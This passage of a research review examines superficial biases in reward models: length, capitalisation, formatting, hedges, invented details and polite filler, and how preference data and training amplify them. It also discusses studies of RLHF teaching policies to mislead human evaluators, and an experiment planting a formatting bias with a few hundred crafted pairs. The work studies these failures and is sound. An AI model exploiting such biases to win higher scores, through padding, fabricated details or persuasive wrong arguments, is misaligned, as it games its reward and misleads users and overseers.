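According to the paper, REFORM keeps a new good answer only if it scores below the original rejected one, and a new bad answer only if it scores above the original chosen one. It then adds these answers to the training data with the correct labels and trains a new reward model from scratch. The additions increased each dataset by 10%, while RRM, a rival method the paper compares with REFORM, used eight times the original data.

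Further training the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs lowered its accuracy on unaltered answers from 68.75% to 51.51%, close to random guessing. Training from scratch lowered it only to 67.01%, and lowered accuracy on HH from 63.28% to 62.69%. With 512 test pairs, these two smaller drops are about nine and three extra mistakes.

REFORM made the reward models more robust on average across the four rewrites, but the chart's caption mentions "a slight drop" for capitals. The drop could mean that the retrained models did worse on capitals than the originals, or only that they improved less than on the other rewrites. The text gives no number to show which.

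The printed example is consistent with a partial improvement. If the second column comes from the retrained model, capitals now lower the chosen answer's score by 0.62 points instead of 2.05, but it still scores below the rejected answer. In the padding and repetition examples, the rewritten answer again scores above the rejected one after retraining.

In the repetition example, retraining may also have overcorrected the reward model. The retrained model appears to give the original chosen answer 3.39 and the version with repeated harmful words 8.75, so it seems to reward repetition that the original model penalised heavily. Pathmanathan and Huang's measure would count this as a success, because it checks only that the rewritten answer beats the rejected one. A single example can't show how common such overcorrection is, but a reward model that is robust on this test may not have learned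 to ignore the feature.

REFORM also doesn't search for capitals in particular, but adds whatever mistakes its search finds. One of the printed examples, labelled as capitalisation, mixes erratic capitals with misspellings and also refuses a request that both original answers carried out. Training on such an answer would not teach the new model about capitals alone, which may be why REFORM helped less with capitals.

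### Bold type, emoji and extra spaces

Researchers have tested other typographic features more carefully than capitals. Wang and colleagues, who measured the effect of lists on Skywork-V2-8B, also tested six other formatting features. They had three language models, each from a different company, make the smallest edit that would add the feature to an answer, then averaged the change in score. Using three models makes it less likely that one editor's habits explain the results.

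On a broad mix of 512 prompts, only bold type clearly raised the score, by 0.39. Italics lowered it by 0.60, exclamation marks by 1.02 and emoji by 2.20. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, an answer with emoji would have about a 10% chance of being preferred to an otherwise identical one without them. The size of the effect depended on the task, and in everyday how-to guides bold type raised the score by 1.04 and emoji lowered it by 1.48.

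Wang and colleagues did not test capitals, and these results give little basis for guessing how capitals would affect the score. Bold type, italics and exclamation marks can all add emphasis, but Skywork-V2-8B rewards bold type and penalises italics and exclamation marks.

Their result on triple spaces is a closer parallel to capitalisation, because extra spaces also leave every word unchanged. They found it by accident while using a language model to search for biases. The language model reads a set of answers with their scores and proposes features that might explain the differences. The researchers measure how each feature affects the reward model's score and how often the language-model judge prefers answers that have it. They keep the features that raise the score most and that the judge prefers least often, ask for variations on them, and repeat.

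One answer to the prompts about political opinions happened to contain a typo, which led the search towards typography. Spelling mistakes lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 and repeated words lowered it by 0.76. But extra spacing between words raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41, even though the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. Triple spaces also raised the score on most, but not all, topics that called for a conversational answer in plain text. The search also found less superficial faults, including a preference for invented details.

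A broader survey suggests that reward models are often sensitive to the exact form of a text. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models on ten kinds of change to prompts or answers, measuring how much each change reduced the predicted probability that the better answer would win. In the chat tests, adding spaces around punctuation in the prompt caused a statistically significant fall in 3 models, random typing errors in 11, and replacing key words in the answers with synonyms in 20. Like a change of case, synonyms give the model different codes for roughly the same meaning, although they can also shift the meaning slightly.

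None of the ten changes alters the case of the answers; the closest adds quotation marks and other emphasis to the user's instructions. None of these five studies tests whether a reward model still scores the correct one highest when factual answers are written entirely in capitals. Dillitzer and colleagues put whole factual questions in capitals, but they measured how well language models answered them, not how a reward model would score the answers. The existing evidence on reward models covers single words with no right answer and selected words in safety data, so it doesn't show whether capitals can make a false statement outscore a true one.

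## When does a wrong answer outscore a right one?

Researchers can check answers to maths problems, programming tasks and plain factual questions, so they can test whether a superficial feature has made a wrong answer outscore a right one. Several tests have found such reversals, mostly when the two answers differ greatly in length or layout. The longer answer doesn't always benefit, since some recent reward models can score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

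### Padded answers to maths problems

Fein and colleagues took grade-school maths problems and, for each problem, compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer and a padded version of that correct answer. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one wrong attempt. The same model then rewrote the correct attempt at two to three times the length, adding explanation but keeping the final result.

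The wrong answers and the concise correct ones were about equally long, so length could have had little effect on which of the two a reward model scored higher. Padding made the correct answer about 2.6 times as long as the wrong one. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct answer higher.

| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer padded | Change (points) |
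|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

When the answers are of similar length, the DeBERTa model performs no better than chance, so it apparently can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on these problems. Its 83.7% must come from length, or from something that comes with it, such as extra explanation. On a benchmark whose correct answers happened to be longer, the model would have seemed good at judging maths.

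Fein and colleagues did not pad the wrong answers, but we can estimate the effect of doing so. If the DeBERTa model can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, a padded wrong answer should beat a concise correct one about as often as a padded correct answer beats a concise wrong one. Padding the wrong answers would then lower the model's accuracy to around 16%.

The four newer models are much better at the maths, but padding lowers the accuracy of all of them, and the Allen Institute's model drops the most. On at least 25% of problems, it scored the correct answer above the wrong one when the correct answer was concise, but below it when the correct answer was padded.

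Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Developers trained the newer models on data chosen to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues argue that such efforts can create the opposite bias. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the newer models also differ from the DeBERTa model in architecture and the rest of their training data. A proper test would compare the same model trained with and without the data selection.

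The rewriting may also have contributed. The paper describes checking the answers before the 8-billion-parameter model expanded them. A model of that size could introduce a mistake or a confusing step while adding 300 words, so some of the lower scores might be deserved.

A reward model can penalise padding in maths answers and still give longer answers higher scores in general. The Allen Institute's model penalised padding more than any other model in the table, but on RewardBench 2 it tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.37.

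### How often does length decide the choice?

A language model rarely writes two answers to the same problem that differ in length as much as the padded pairs do. Fein and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, using best-of-n sampling with 64 attempts at each maths problem. Averaged over the five reward models, the highest-scoring attempt was correct 62.1% of the time. Removing the length signal from the reward models raised this only to 62.8%.

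Length therefore seems to have caused few of the wrong choices in that test. The correlation between length and score among the 64 attempts at a problem was also weak, with an average absolute value of 0.076. This is reassuring for developers who select from an ordinary model's answers. The result applies less to a policy in training, which can learn to write much longer or shorter answers than it did at the start.

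In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated plainly. Across four sets of questions, the hedge lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice maths, all five models scored the hedged correct answer below the plain wrong one more than half the time. The Llama-based Skywork model scored the correct answer higher in only 26.5% of these comparisons.

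The hedge made the correct answer longer, so a preference for length can't explain the result. A hedge also isn't purely superficial, since it tells the reader how confident the writer is. But anyone who wants the right answer would still prefer a hedged correct answer to a confident wrong one.

### Crossing correctness with style

Adding one phrase to a wrong answer can be enough to make it outscore a right one. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B to score three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead. The correct description says that it illustrates quantum superposition and scores 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the description wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the end of the wrong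 version raises its score to 4.66, above that of the correct description.

The extra clause raises the score by 0.19 points, while the factual error lowers it by only 0.01. The clause is true but adds almost no information about the cat, so the wrong answer scores higher almost entirely because it is wordier.

Liu and colleagues built the benchmark RM-Bench to test this systematically. Each prompt comes with a correct and a wrong answer, mostly written by GPT-4o. For 529 maths problems and 228 programming tasks, they sampled several attempts and checked them automatically. For 129 factual questions, they had GPT-4o insert errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators confirmed the errors. Another 441 prompts concern safety, where the better answer is often a refusal, so this part doesn't test factual correctness.

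GPT-4o usually writes detailed answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. The researchers had it remove the Markdown to produce a detailed plain version, and then summarise that to produce a concise one. With three versions of each answer, there are nine ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, which RM-Bench divides into three groups:

- In Easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
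- In Normal pairs, both answers have the same style.
- In Hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three difficulty levels. Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models in 2024, averaged 70.1% across the benchmark but only 46.6% on Hard pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. In more than half of those pairs, it scored the wrong answer above the correct one.

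### Hard scores in 2026

Two papers from 2026 report similar figures, though mostly for older reward models. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a public Skywork dataset. Over five training runs, it averaged 87.6% on Easy pairs, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard.

The elaborate style behaves roughly like a fixed bonus for whichever answer has it. It raises the log-odds of the model preferring the correct answer by about 1.1 when the correct answer has it, and lowers them by about 1.2 when the wrong answer does. In accuracy, the loss on Hard pairs (28 points) is much bigger than the gain on Easy ones (17 points), mainly because accuracy can't rise above 100%. The fixed bonus is only an approximation, because the accuracies average over many pairs with different leads.

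In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models on the Hard pairs and on Arena-StyleConflict. They built Arena-StyleConflict from people's votes between chatbot answers to test how well reward models identify the preferred answer when style conflicts with that preference.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |
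| GRM, Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| GRM, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 60.0% | 22.9% |

The Skywork-V2 model dates from 2025 and the other four from 2024. It is the smallest of the five but has the highest Hard score, which suggests some progress. Wang, Donoway and Murfet credit the Skywork-V2 family with state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting on RM-Bench, so the larger members probably score higher still. The scores in the table shouldn't be taken as typical of the best reward models now available.

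However, the same Skywork-V2 model scores the answer voters preferred higher in only 22.9% of the Arena-StyleConflict pairs, the second-lowest result. Low scores are expected on a set built around such conflicts, and votes reflect taste as well as correctness. Even so, a high RM-Bench score evidently doesn't guarantee that a reward model will judge answers in everyday chat independently of their style.

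Hard scores also combine the effects of length, Markdown formatting and extra information, so a low score could come from any of them. The mixture varies by subject. In the factual questions, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406. The averages are 319 and 504 in maths, and 503 and 623 in programming.

A detailed 400-token answer with an inserted error may still contain many true statements that a correct 40-token summary leaves out, and some readers might find it more useful. RM-Bench counts the summary as better in every case. That is the right rule for a developer who wants to select accurate answers, but it means the Hard score measures how strongly a reward model weighs accuracy against everything else, rather than superficial bias alone.

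### When the layout gives the answer away

A reward model can also look accurate on a benchmark because the correct and wrong answers are laid out differently. Wu and colleagues found this in the maths problems of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Every correct solution used a typesetting command to put its result in a box, while every wrong one put the result under the heading "Answer". A reward model could get full marks on these problems just by favouring boxed results.

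They therefore swapped the two formats. In a problem that asks for an angle of a triangle inscribed in a circle, the swap puts the correct result of 76 degrees under the heading and the wrong result of 90 degrees in the box. The reasoning and the numbers are unchanged. In the worst case they highlight, the swap reduced a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

If the model had relied only on format, its accuracy would have fallen close to zero, so the mathematics clearly affected its scores too. But the swap moves the format cue from the correct answer to the wrong one rather than removing it. If both answers had used the same format, accuracy would presumably have been between 73% and 95%, and that figure would be the best measure of how well the reward model judges the maths.

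The swap is one of 28 kinds of edit in reWordBench, which Wu and colleagues applied to ten leading reward models. In one of the deliberately misleading edits, they added the comment "bad" after each line of a correct program and "good" after each line of a wrong one, which doesn't change how either program runs. The more adversarial edits often pushed accuracy below 50%.

Other edits change both answers in the same way, such as by adding typos, so any new mistakes by the reward model show that its scores are unstable, not that typos raise scores. The benchmark's averages combine results from these edits with results from edits that favour the wrong answer.

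Wu and colleagues also trained a standard reward model of their own. Its accuracy on reasoning tasks (maths and programming) fell from 86.6% to an average of 65.9% across all the edits. Accuracy fell by only 4.9 points when a language model reworded the prompt and both answers, but by an average of 21.9 points with the other edits. The reward model was therefore much more robust to rewording than to changes in format or text inserted around the answer.

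### Invented details

A wrong answer to a factual question can gain points from details that look like evidence of knowledge. Wang and colleagues, whose automated search found that triple spaces raised the scores given by Skywork-V2-8B, also ran the search on questions about plausible-sounding events that never happened. They found a preference for short, unsourced quotations attributed to a named official.

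The researchers suspected that this was part of a broader pattern, so they had language models add specific false details about the made-up event to answers, keeping them subtle enough not to be obviously wrong. The edits raised the score by an average of 2.52 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that lead means a 93% chance that people would prefer the edited answer. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred it only 15.6% of the time.

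Invented details have a much larger effect than bold type or extra spaces, but they are not a superficial feature, because they change what the answer claims. Length is unlikely to be the main cause, since the editing models had instructions not to change the length or content much beyond adding the feature. A more likely reason is that names, dates and quotations usually come from someone who knows the subject. A reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it can't check whether an event took place, and it may score signs of knowledge instead.

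The result covers one reward model and questions of one narrow type, which a language model wrote for the test. It probably overstates the problem for questions about real events, where the reward model may have learned some of the facts. But people do ask chatbots about things that don't exist, and an admission of ignorance would be at a serious disadvantage there.

The search also found that ending an answer to a Python debugging question with "Hope this helps!", which has no factual content, raised its score by a statistically significant amount. The judge did not significantly prefer answers without the phrase, so this effect may be harmless, but it shows that a leading reward model can still reward politeness.

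### "Paris" and "Rome"

Polite filler had a clearer effect on the reward model that Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) studied in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. The model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on Anthropic's HH dataset. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as swearing or repeated text. Riggs and Brinkmann trained autoencoders on six of the reward model's layers, then removed individual features to see how the score changed.

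When the researchers added "Thank you. No problem!" to the correct answer "France's capital is Paris", its score rose considerably. One group of features responded to the added words. Removing four of these features eliminated much of the gain, and all of it for two of the versions tested. This links the gain to parts of the network that respond to the polite words, which is stronger evidence than a change in score alone.

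The filler was on a correct answer, so the result shows that filler can raise a score, but not that it can put a wrong answer ahead of a right one. In another case from the study, "I don't know" was the intended reply, but it scored −7.19, below the irrelevant statement "Paris is the capital of France." Punctuation explained part of the gap, because answers scored higher with it. Removing the feature for "I don't know" raised the score but didn't fully close the gap.

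This reward model was weak even for its time, and Riggs attributes much of its crude behaviour to the small underlying language model and the inconsistent HH data. The prompts were also short and written to provoke the effect. The results show how a reward model can reward filler, but they are little evidence of how common this is today.

In a newer example, by contrast, the shorter answer scored higher. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* describes a reward model based on Qwen3-32B, with extra training that makes its output meaningful after every token instead of only at the end. Asked for the capital of Italy, the model gave the highest final score to the single word "Rome". The score for "It is Rome" dipped on the opening words and rose sharply at the name, but ended lower.

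Adding true information lowered the score too. The score for "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" fell when the extra phrase began and only partly recovered once the phrase turned out to be accurate. The false additions "GA" (which would place Rome in the US state of Georgia) and "The City of Love" also lowered the score.

The two models differ in size, training data and training method, and one test used polite phrases while the other used factual ones, so the results don't establish that reward models rewarded filler in 2024 and penalised it by 2026. The Rome example is a single question, and every answer contained the correct city, so it doesn't show whether a long wrong answer such as "Milan, the historic capital of Italy" would score lower than "Rome". It does fit the maths results, in which newer reward models gave correct answers lower scores for unnecessary words.

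### When the reward model can't see the evidence

Some reward models can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones because they don't receive the information needed to check them. This is the central issue in a dispute about *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. They reported that RLHF made language models better at convincing human evaluators but no more accurate, and that this happened unintentionally under ordinary training practices.

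In one of their tasks, the policy was given a long story and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and write an argument for it. The researchers trained the policy with PPO, using either a task-specific reward model or a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. The scores rose during training, but accuracy did not.

Other researchers, who had planned to build on the work, examined the code and raised two objections. First, both reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, without the story, so they could score how convincing the argument sounded but not whether the story supported it. Second, the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of the story, usually far too little to answer the question. When the researchers reran the original set-up, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98%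 of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the reward model and the policy. Accuracy rose along with the score and reached about 70%. In the original experiment it was about 50%, no better than guessing.

The missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. The critics had also switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had asked it to give its reasoning before its answer. When they kept those changes but again withheld most of the story, accuracy was much lower overall, but it still did not fall as the score rose, so at least one of the other changes must have helped to prevent the original result. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or test the reward model made for the task.

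Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length documents. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task's own reward model to imitate human evaluators who don't have time to read a long source. Earlier experiments on supervising AI had done something similar. The critics answered that the paper didn't mention this choice, and that the judges in those earlier experiments had other information to help them.

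The reply's point about human supervision is fair, since people often rate answers they can't check. But it also concedes that the reward model had no access to the story, which matters most here. The experiment shows what can happen when a reward model can judge only how an argument reads. It can't show that a reward model with access to the story would still score the more persuasive wrong answer higher. The experiment also didn't vary length or layout separately, so we can't tell which features made the arguments convincing.

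## How do these biases get in from human preferences?

A reward model may favour long answers because the people who labelled its training data like long answers. Or those people may care only about quality, but the better answers happen to be longer. Training can then exaggerate either pattern, because length is much easier to detect than accuracy. In all of these cases, the data show people choosing the longer answer more often than not, so experiments are needed to tell the causes apart.

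### How a 60% majority becomes a rule

In the earlier example, people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and a reward model that could only count words learned to score the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) higher, or about 0.41. This lowers the average loss only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.673, but nothing in the data counteracts it. A gap of that size is enough to put a longer wrong answer ahead of a correct one whose content gives it a lead of less than 0.41.

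The gap between the two answers' scores exactly predicts how often people choose the longer one, which is 60% of the time. But best-of-n sampling picks the answer with the highest score, so when two answers are otherwise equal, it always picks the longer one. The same would happen if only 51% of people preferred the longer answer, although the gap would then be only 0.04.

A reward model can learn to favour length even if nobody likes long answers. Suppose people always choose the more accurate answer, which happens to be the longer one in 60% of pairs. A model that sees only length then learns the same 0.41 as before. A model that could always recognise the more accurate answer would not need length, but in practice a reward model has only an unreliable sign of accuracy. If this sign points to the right answer 55% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to length, the best prediction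 adds ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, for the sign and 0.41 for length. The model therefore favours the longer answer whenever the two conflict. If the sign were right 70% of the time, it would add 0.85, and the model would favour the answer it points to.

Even an ideal learner therefore decides the hard cases by length. This fits the earlier finding by Ghazaryan and Dönmez that reward models relied on length when the options were hard to tell apart by content. Real networks may rely on length more than an ideal learner would.

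### Do people vote for longer answers?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it blamed the chatbot's wordiness partly on trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, but gave no figures. A year later, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo) reported that crowdworkers tended to underestimate the number of factual errors in answers written in an assertive tone. Labels like these can train a reward model to favour that tone even when the annotators are trying to judge accuracy.

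Much larger samples come from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, giving each chatbot a strength in place of a score for each answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind the site adjusted this ranking for style:

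log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (difference in style)

The difference in length is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), standardised. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

With four features in the regression, the coefficient γ was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. That length coefficient means a difference of one standard deviation in length raised a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists came from their association with length. Adjusting for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

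Those coefficients describe chatbots from 2024, but voters in newer arenas still favour long answers. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If the remaining votes were ties, the longer answer won more than three quarters of the votes that picked a winner. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Voters also favoured answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought.

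Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Their results show how hard it is to attribute wins to any one feature. A one-standard-deviation difference in the use of bold type was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when they tested bold type alone, 19% when they included four other formatting features, and 11% when they added length, vocabulary and sentence structure. In this last model, length was associated with 8.3% higher odds. Varied vocabulary had a stronger association, at 16.8%, and was nearly unrelated to length.

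### Taste or quality?

These votes don't show that people like length for its own sake. LMSYS acknowledges that a chain of reasoning could make an answer both longer and better. If style merely distracted voters from quality, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to independent tests of capability. Zilinskas and colleagues made the full adjustment for style, which moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten places, but found no evidence that the new ranking measured capability better.

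In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had a language model rate the accuracy of both answers in each of about 128,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. They then estimated how much voters valued accuracy, style and the chatbot itself. Accuracy mattered most, but style still mattered after they accounted for accuracy. However, an accuracy rating doesn't capture everything a longer answer might add, such as a useful example.

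Voters also differed widely in their tastes, including how much they valued accuracy and whether they liked long answers. In simulations, choosing among ten chatbots' answers based on the prompt beat the best single chatbot 54% of the time, and 65% of the time when the choice also considered the user's tastes. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the answer has to average over these differences, so it may reward length correctly for the typical voter but incorrectly for many others.

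Some voter habits clearly have nothing to do with the quality of the text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that, in votes collected during ordinary chats, people favoured the answer on the left. Answers also had an advantage if they came from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Compar:IA's voters showed no preference for either side. The effect of style can also depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its ranking of search chatbots for style by default, because style affected votes on search differently from votes on ordinary chat.

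### Changing one feature at a time

To find out whether people like a feature itself, researchers can show them counterfactual pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features:

- length, meaning wordier text;
- structure, such as lists;
- jargon;
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user;
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

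For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then made the answer pairs with RATE, Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite method. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then scored the same answers with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data.

The reward models scored the wordier version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. The models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, and people preferred it in 20.9%. The models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, so this is much weaker evidence of bias than the result for wordiness. The models scored sycophantic answers higher slightly less often than people preferred them.

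The result for length contrasts with the arena votes, where longer answers usually win. People seem to like what normally comes with length, such as detail and completeness, but dislike extra words that add little. This suggests that the bias comes from data in which longer answers tend to be better, rather than from annotators who simply enjoy long answers.

The difference may have other causes. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to make the answer longer and "change *nothing* else", which encourages padding. The participants also had to write a justification for each choice, so they may have read more carefully than someone who casually votes on a website. The sample was also small. The 33.7% matches 30 of the 89 pairs left after the researchers removed ties, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Sampling error alone can't explain the gap between people and reward models.

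Individual verdicts were much less reliable than the averages. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report for length implies that only about one in six verdicts was unanimous. Three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree a quarter of the time, although these annotators could also vote for a tie. The paper also reports that the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but some of those conflicts probably reflect noise in the majority vote.

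### From the training data to the score

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers was structured, the annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature's presence and the choice made on the rewritten pairs was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn slight imbalances in the data into stronger preferences.

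Some of this amplification is expected. If the structured answer wins 65.5% of the time in the training data, a reward model that uses only structure learns to score that answer ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, higher. The model then ranks the structured answer first whenever nothing else differs, so a rise from 65.5% to 89.5% is compatible with one that predicts the labels well.

Jargon is harder to explain this way. People rejected the version with more jargon in about four out of five controlled pairs, yet annotators had slightly favoured jargon in the training data. They probably did so because technical terms in ordinary answers tend to come from writers who know the subject. Training on such data is unlikely to teach a reward model that people dislike the jargon itself, because the data rarely includes the same answer with and without it. Bharadwaj and colleagues later added pairs of roughly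 this kind to the training data to correct this.

### When language models supply the labels

Language models that label preference pairs can add their own bias towards longer answers. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's choices with people's on Anthropic's HH dataset. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one, because it still tended to pick the longer one. On a measure that is zero when the judge agrees with people equally often in both cases, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

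The people who labelled the HH data also tended to choose longer answers, so Saito and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned this preference by imitating people. If so, each round of labelling could strengthen it. A language model could turn people's modest preference for longer answers into a rule, and a reward model trained on its labels would then learn that rule.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found a similar difference among several preference datasets. In a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers were on average 20% longer than the others. In a set labelled by GPT-4 for the AlpacaEval benchmark, the preferred answers were 36% longer. The two sets contain different answers, so the comparison is rough. GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links, but people did not.

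What the judge is asked also seems to matter. In UltraFeedback, another dataset labelled by GPT-4, the preferred answers were only 13% longer. GPT-4 rated each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions, and the average rating decided the preference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that format influences a judge less when the judge is asked specific questions like these than when it is asked generally to pick the better answer.

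### Planting a bias with a few hundred pairs

The studies so far trace preferences back to data that researchers did not control. Zhang and colleagues also planted a bias themselves and measured what the reward model learned. They started from about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and removed those containing the format they wanted to test. They then added pairs in which the two answers were identical except that one used bold type or a list, and marked the formatted answer as preferred. The table shows how often the trained reward model preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs, with ties counted as half.

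| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Preferred bold type | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested alone | 79.5% |

The planted pairs are 0.7% of the data, or about 500 at most. That is enough because the two answers in each pair have the same content, and the model can lower its loss on them only by scoring the format. The researchers had also removed every pair that might have taught it otherwise. In ordinary data, bold type appears in many pairs and people sometimes prefer the answer without it, so a few hundred consistent examples would probably have less effect.

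A reward model may also inherit some of its bias from the language model it is built on. In the first row, the preference data had no bold type left, yet the reward model still preferred bold type 57.5% of the time. That is only about two standard errors above 50%, so it could be due to chance. But the researchers had built the reward model on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chatbot that already used bold type and lists heavily. If some of the bias does come from the starting model, cleaning the preference data would not remove all of it.

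### What training adds and what it dilutes

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, which has no connection with Scale AI's arena, compared a reward model before and after training on the HH dataset. Both versions came from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, and had 435 million parameters. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities the dataset was meant to teach. The researchers called the other 17 "spoiler features", because a reward model might learn to reward them by accident. They then fitted a regression:

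score = a constant for the prompt + the sum of β for each feature present

The coefficient β, called the feature's imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same. Training on HH raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09. The imprint of eloquence, one of the spoiler features, fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

Eloquence was therefore still associated with higher scores after training on HH, but the reward model did not acquire this preference from HH, whose labels weakened it. The preference could have come from the underlying language model or from the three datasets used to train the earlier version, which covered question answering, summaries and synthetic instructions. A regression can't show that eloquence itself caused the higher scores, since eloquent texts may also be better in ways that the 19 labels miss.

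The trained model still gave the higher score to the response that humans had rejected in 26% of the HH pairs. Revel and colleagues found that many of these human choices were questionable. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that both versions of the model got wrong, compared with 86% of the pairs that both got right. Either GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model make some of the same mistakes, or some of the human labels are wrong, in which case learning every label would make a reward model worse.

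### A rule for new answers, exceptions learned by heart

Reward models can also treat answers they have trained on differently from new ones. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model 25 times on different parts of a dataset, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 of the runs and absent from the other five. They could then calculate, for each pair,

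memorisation = P(correct ranking, pair in training data) − P(correct ranking, pair held out)

If a model ranks a pair correctly with probability 0.9 after training on it but only 0.3 after training without it, the memorisation score is 0.6. The model has memorised the correct ranking, because what it learned from other pairs favours the wrong answer.

They applied this to two collections of human choices, PRISM with about 58,000 pairs and Community with about 137,000. The reward models usually ranked a pair correctly without training on it when people had chosen the longer or more complex answer, but tended to get it right only after training on it when people had chosen the shorter or simpler one. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorisation scores often had very brief chosen answers, some just one word long.

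This is the clearest evidence that training exaggerates the role of length. The reward models could have learned when brevity is better from the many cases in the data where people preferred the short answer, but they learned a general preference for long answers and memorised many of the exceptions. Accuracy on the training data hides this problem because the memorised pairs count as correct. On a new prompt, the model relies on length, which matters most when a policy is writing answers that nobody has labelled.

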